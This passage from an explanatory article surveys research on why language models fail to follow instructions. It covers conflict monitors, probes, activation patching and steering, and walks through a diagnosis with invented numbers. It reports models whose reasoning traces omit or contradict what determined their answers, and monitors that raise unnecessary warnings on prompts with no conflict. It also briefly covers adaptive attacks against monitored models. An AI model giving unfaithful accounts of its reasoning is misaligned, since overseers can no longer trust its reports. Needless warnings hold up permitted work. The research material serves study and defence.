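A model may still have access to an instruction that its trace omits. In a smaller experiment, the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the last message asked for French. Gemma followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet it almost always answered correctly when asked whether the last message conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether its own reply had broken one.

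The researchers used this ability to build two repairs. With an input monitor, the model checks the conversation for conflicts while it prepares its answer, and starts again with a warning if it finds one. With an output monitor, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if necessary. The output monitor worked better on the rule conflicts, reducing failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. But in Gemma it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

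Both repairs have weaknesses. Claude's monitors raised unnecessary warnings on 12% to 14% of prompts whose rules did not conflict. Against an attacker that kept adapting its messages, the input monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the output monitor reduced them by 30%.

The repairs can also help test a diagnosis. An input monitor has no access to the answer, so it cannot catch a realisation failure. If a warning about the input fixes the problem, the cause is more likely to be identification or resolution. If the problem remains until the model reviews its draft, the cause is more likely to be realisation.

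Most benchmark prompts in earlier sections contain compatible constraints from a single user, so the model has few conflicts to resolve. It can still fail at identification or realisation.

### How far to trust a trace

This method works only if the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. *Answer Engineering* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had determined their answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 failed traces from a task with whole-number answers. In 434 of them (62%), a reader could not derive the model's number from the reasoning. Some traces stopped early, some contradicted the answer, and in others the model confirmed a number that had appeared before it began to count.

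On ordinary IFEval constraints, the content of a trace also predicts compliance poorly. Senthil Kumar found almost no correlation between a trace's relevance to a constraint and success for precision constraints (−0.05) or planning constraints, and only a weak correlation for neutral ones (0.15). A second measure of relevance gave a correlation of 0.21 for precision constraints, so even the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

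A trace is therefore more useful for suggesting an explanation than for confirming one. If the trace describes a 100-word limit as applying to each bullet point, a developer can state in the prompt that the limit covers the whole summary and see whether compliance improves.

### Signals of success in the activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

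P(success) = σ(w · x + b)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the predicted probability of success.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes on four small models. They combined each of five constraint types from IFEval, such as required and forbidden words, with the same 100 tasks. Checkers marked whether each model's answers followed the constraints, and the probes predicted this from the activations just before the answer began. The table shows the chance that a probe ranked a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

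| Model | New tasks, familiar constraint types | New constraint type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The probes carried over to new tasks but not to new constraint types. Increasing the number of types to 25 did not help.

Some of the probe's success on new tasks may come from recognising the constraint type. The test appears to pool all five types, and models follow some types more often than others, so a probe could predict many results just by detecting the type in the prompt. Phi-3, which had the highest score, always complied with one of the five. Separate scores for each type would show how much this matters.

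Heo and colleagues also shifted the models' activations along the probe's direction. This raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while shifts in random directions lowered it. The probe's direction therefore has a small influence on behaviour. In tests of the two Llama models on 20 prompts that forbid certain words, rewording the prompt moved activations along this direction more than making the constraint easier or the task more familiar did. This fits the evidence from IFEval++ that small models can fail when only the wording changes.

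Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested whether different constraints share a signal in a model's activations. They used three models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters and nine tasks, including word counts, JSON, required words, topic and sentiment. They gave the models prepared answers, half of which met the request. Each wrong answer was a good answer to another version of the prompt, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words. The probes were used to detect from the activations whether each answer complied.

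A general probe trained on all nine tasks averaged 63% to 72% accuracy, depending on the model. That is only about 4 to 8 points below the average of nine probes each trained on one task, and the general probe slightly outperformed the single-task probe on the topic task. The gap alone is weak evidence against a shared signal.

Two further tests are more informative. In the first, most specialised probes did poorly on tasks other than their own, although Llama 3.1 8B's topic probe reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and forbidden words. The second test removed from the activations the information that the general probe relied on. Most specialised probes were about as accurate afterwards, so they did not depend on that information.

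The signals do not follow the usual categories either. IFEval puts required and forbidden words in the same category, keywords. When Rocchetti and Ferrara grouped the tasks by the similarity of their signals, these two fell into the same group in Gemma 2 2B but into different groups in Llama and Qwen2.5 0.5B. A taxonomy based on one model's activations might therefore not suit another.

### Why the two probe studies can both be right

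In all the studies, a signal for one constraint type was of little use for another, but their findings on timing seem to conflict. Heo and colleagues could predict success before the answer began, whereas Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes were near chance until the answer started and then reached 85% to 95%. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor compliance as they write rather than plan it in advance.

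Rocchetti and Ferrara's design cannot support the conclusion about planning, because they paired the same prompts with both right and wrong answers. Before an answer starts, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so identical activations had both labels, and no probe of those activations could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

Heo and colleagues tested whether a model's activations predict its own success, while Rocchetti and Ferrara tested whether they reflect compliance in a text given to the model. A model could have both kinds of signal, each specific to a constraint type.

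Weak transfer between probes also does not rule out a shared process. A model might count words and characters in the same way but represent the two results along different directions, so a probe trained on one would fail on the other.

### Following a forbidden word through the layers

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so activation patching is a more direct test of cause. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

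Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used this method to study bans on a single word in Qwen2.5 7B. The 2,500 prompts called for one-word answers, such as the capital of France with "Paris" forbidden. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word without the ban. The chance that it broke the ban rose with P₀:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A ban on the most natural answer is therefore harder to obey, like rules that oppose a coding agent's default behaviour.

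Rana then compared the word's probability with and without the ban. The table covers the 624 prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 40% |

Naming a word in order to ban it can make a model more likely to use it, but this accounts for a minority of the failures. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the cases where the model avoided the word.

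Attention did not explain the failures. Attention determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given token. Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Qi and colleagues found that seven models attended more to the constraints when they got a mathematics problem wrong than when they got it right, so a model can attend to a constraint and still fail.

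With the ban in place, successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana copied activations from the run without the ban into the run with it, at the position where the model chooses its first word. This had almost no effect in the first 18 layers. In the later layers, it made the forbidden word more likely (by up to 0.38) on prompts where the model had complied, and less likely (by up to 0.15) on prompts where it had failed. The decrease is what one would expect if the ban had sometimes encouraged the word.

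The value of 0.38 comes from the last layer, where patching restores the prediction the model makes without the ban, so its size is not evidence about where the ban takes effect. Earlier layers may also process the ban at other positions in the prompt, so the experiment shows when the ban affects the choice of word, but not when the model first processes it. The experiment also covers only one model and one-word answers. In a summary of complaints, the model has more room to avoid "failure" because it can choose a synonym or rewrite the sentence.

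Senthil Kumar used activation patching on IFEval prompts that Qwen3 passed with reasoning on or off, but not both. He copied activations from the mode that passed into the mode that failed, one layer and component at a time, and only from the stage where the model reads the prompt. At least one patch restored compliance in 52% of 156 precision cases and 31% of 59 planning cases. This suggests that some failures depend on how the model processes the prompt before it writes any reasoning.

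The comparison between the groups is uneven because they differ in whether reasoning helped. For precision constraints, the run without reasoning passed, so a patch might work by carrying over the signal that turns reasoning off. In the planning cases, reasoning helped, and a patch to the prompt cannot replace calculations the model makes in its trace. In cases where any patch worked, more than three quarters of the patches did, so the results do not identify a single layer as the cause.

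### Steering towards a constraint

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, used it to test individual constraints in four small models. They collected activations at the end of prompts with and without an instruction and averaged the difference:

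v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations without it)

They then scaled *v* and added it to one layer while the model answered new prompts. If the model follows the instruction even when the prompt omits it, *v* must carry something that can produce the behaviour.

Without any instruction or steering, the models met about 10% of the format constraints by chance. Steering raised this to about 30%. Increasing the weight of a vector built from requests for brief answers cut one film plot from 324 words to 23. Vectors for particular words also made models use those words more often.

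Stolfo and colleagues found that adding the vector for a banned word promoted the word instead of suppressing it, which fits Rana's finding that banning a word can raise its probability. They got better results by subtracting a vector built for including the word.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu et al., 2026) compared several steering methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The five constraints were lowercase letters, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the exact ending "Hope this helps!". Answers also had to be coherent and address the user's question. The table shows the average pass rates.

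| Model | No instruction or steering | Best steering method | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |

Steering clearly changed behaviour but was much less reliable than asking for the behaviour in the prompt. It worked better for writing in lowercase than for ending with a question, and no steering method produced the exact ending.

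Stolfo and colleagues also had trouble with exact endings. They suggest that their vector averaged over prompts with different closing sentences and so lost the specific words. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Cai and colleagues used the same closing sentence every time.

The source of the activations may matter more. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention the same and changed only the text and position the activations came from, and this greatly affected how well steering worked. The strongest signals came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. At the end of a prompt, the model is about to start its answer, so a vector taken there may contain little about the answer's closing sentence. A failed steering attempt therefore does not show that the model has no representation of the constraint.

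These experiments are good causal evidence that activations can control lowercase, brevity and the use of particular words. They are weaker evidence about how models normally follow instructions, since a written request may work through a different process, and they cannot show why a particular answer failed.

### A worked diagnosis

Developers who use a commercial model usually cannot inspect its activations, so they work mainly from its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer asks a model to summarise 200 reports on customer complaints under four constraints, and also tests each constraint alone.

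| Constraint | Pass rate alone |
|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 95% |
| Under 100 words | 60% |
| Include "refund" | 98% |
| Avoid "failure" | 97% |

If the constraints failed independently, the model would meet all four in 54% of the summaries (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.97). It meets all four in only 20%. With 200 summaries, a gap of 34 points is too large to be due to chance.

The developer starts with the checker, because a faulty one would distort every later test. She counts the words in 40 failed summaries by hand and finds that the checker counts the dash before each bullet point as a word, so it has wrongly failed several summaries of 94 to 99 words. After she fixes the checker and regrades the saved answers, the prompt-level pass rate rises to 26%. The pass rates for single constraints stay the same, because the summaries written to test the word limit alone contained no bullet points.

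The next step is to test the constraints alone and in pairs. The word limit fails 40% of the time on its own, so it needs attention whatever else is wrong. Five of the six pairs pass at about the rate predicted by multiplying their separate pass rates. The exception is the list with the word limit, which passes only 30% of the time instead of the predicted 57%. Multiplying 30% by the pass rates for the other two constraints gives 29%, close to the 26% observed for all four together, so this pair explains most of the remaining gap.

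The developer then checks whether the two constraints conflict. They are compatible, since five bullet points of 15 words each would meet both. When they appear together, the model still writes a list 95% of the time, so the word limit has no effect there, but the list makes the limit harder to meet, and the model keeps to it only 32% of the time.

To see what the word limit changes, the developer removes it and keeps the other three constraints. Without the limit, the summaries average 210 words, compared with 118 with it, and only 3% have fewer than 100. The model is clearly responding to the limit, even though it often exceeds it.

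The next step is to reword the limit. Three paraphrases produce pass rates of 30% to 34%, and a version stating that the limit covers the whole list gives 33%. The exact wording therefore makes little difference, and the model is unlikely to be applying the limit to each bullet point.

Finally, the developer reads the traces behind 40 of the remaining failures, using the search method from *IFHierBench* (2026) of choosing a distinctive phrase from each constraint and finding where it first appears. The phrase "100 words" appears in 37 of the 40 traces. In 29 of those, the model plans a bullet point for each of seven or eight complaints, estimates that they will fit, and then writes too much. This looks like what *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* calls a realisation failure.

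Other results would have suggested different causes:

| Test | Different result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the checker | The repair raises the pass rate to about 54% | Faulty checker |
| Test alone and in pairs | Every pair passes as expected, but compliance falls gradually as constraints are added | Overload |
| Look for a conflict | No answer could meet both constraints | Contradictory prompt |
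| Withhold the instruction | Summaries are about as long with the limit as without it | Overlooked limit, or a habit the model cannot override |
| Reword the instruction | Only the version about the whole list passes much more often | Misread scope |
| Reword the instruction | Several paraphrases give very different pass rates | Sensitivity to wording |
| Read the trace | The trace never mentions the limit | Possible identification failure |
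| Read the trace | The trace gives another instruction priority over the limit | Resolution failure |

Because the traces may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers, the developer checks the explanation by changing the prompt. The new version asks for at most five bullet points of no more than 15 words each, which should help if the model was planning too many points. The share of summaries that meet the original four constraints rises from 26% to 49%. Most of the remaining failures still exceed the word limit, so the developer can have a program count the words in each draft and send any that are too long back to the model for revision.
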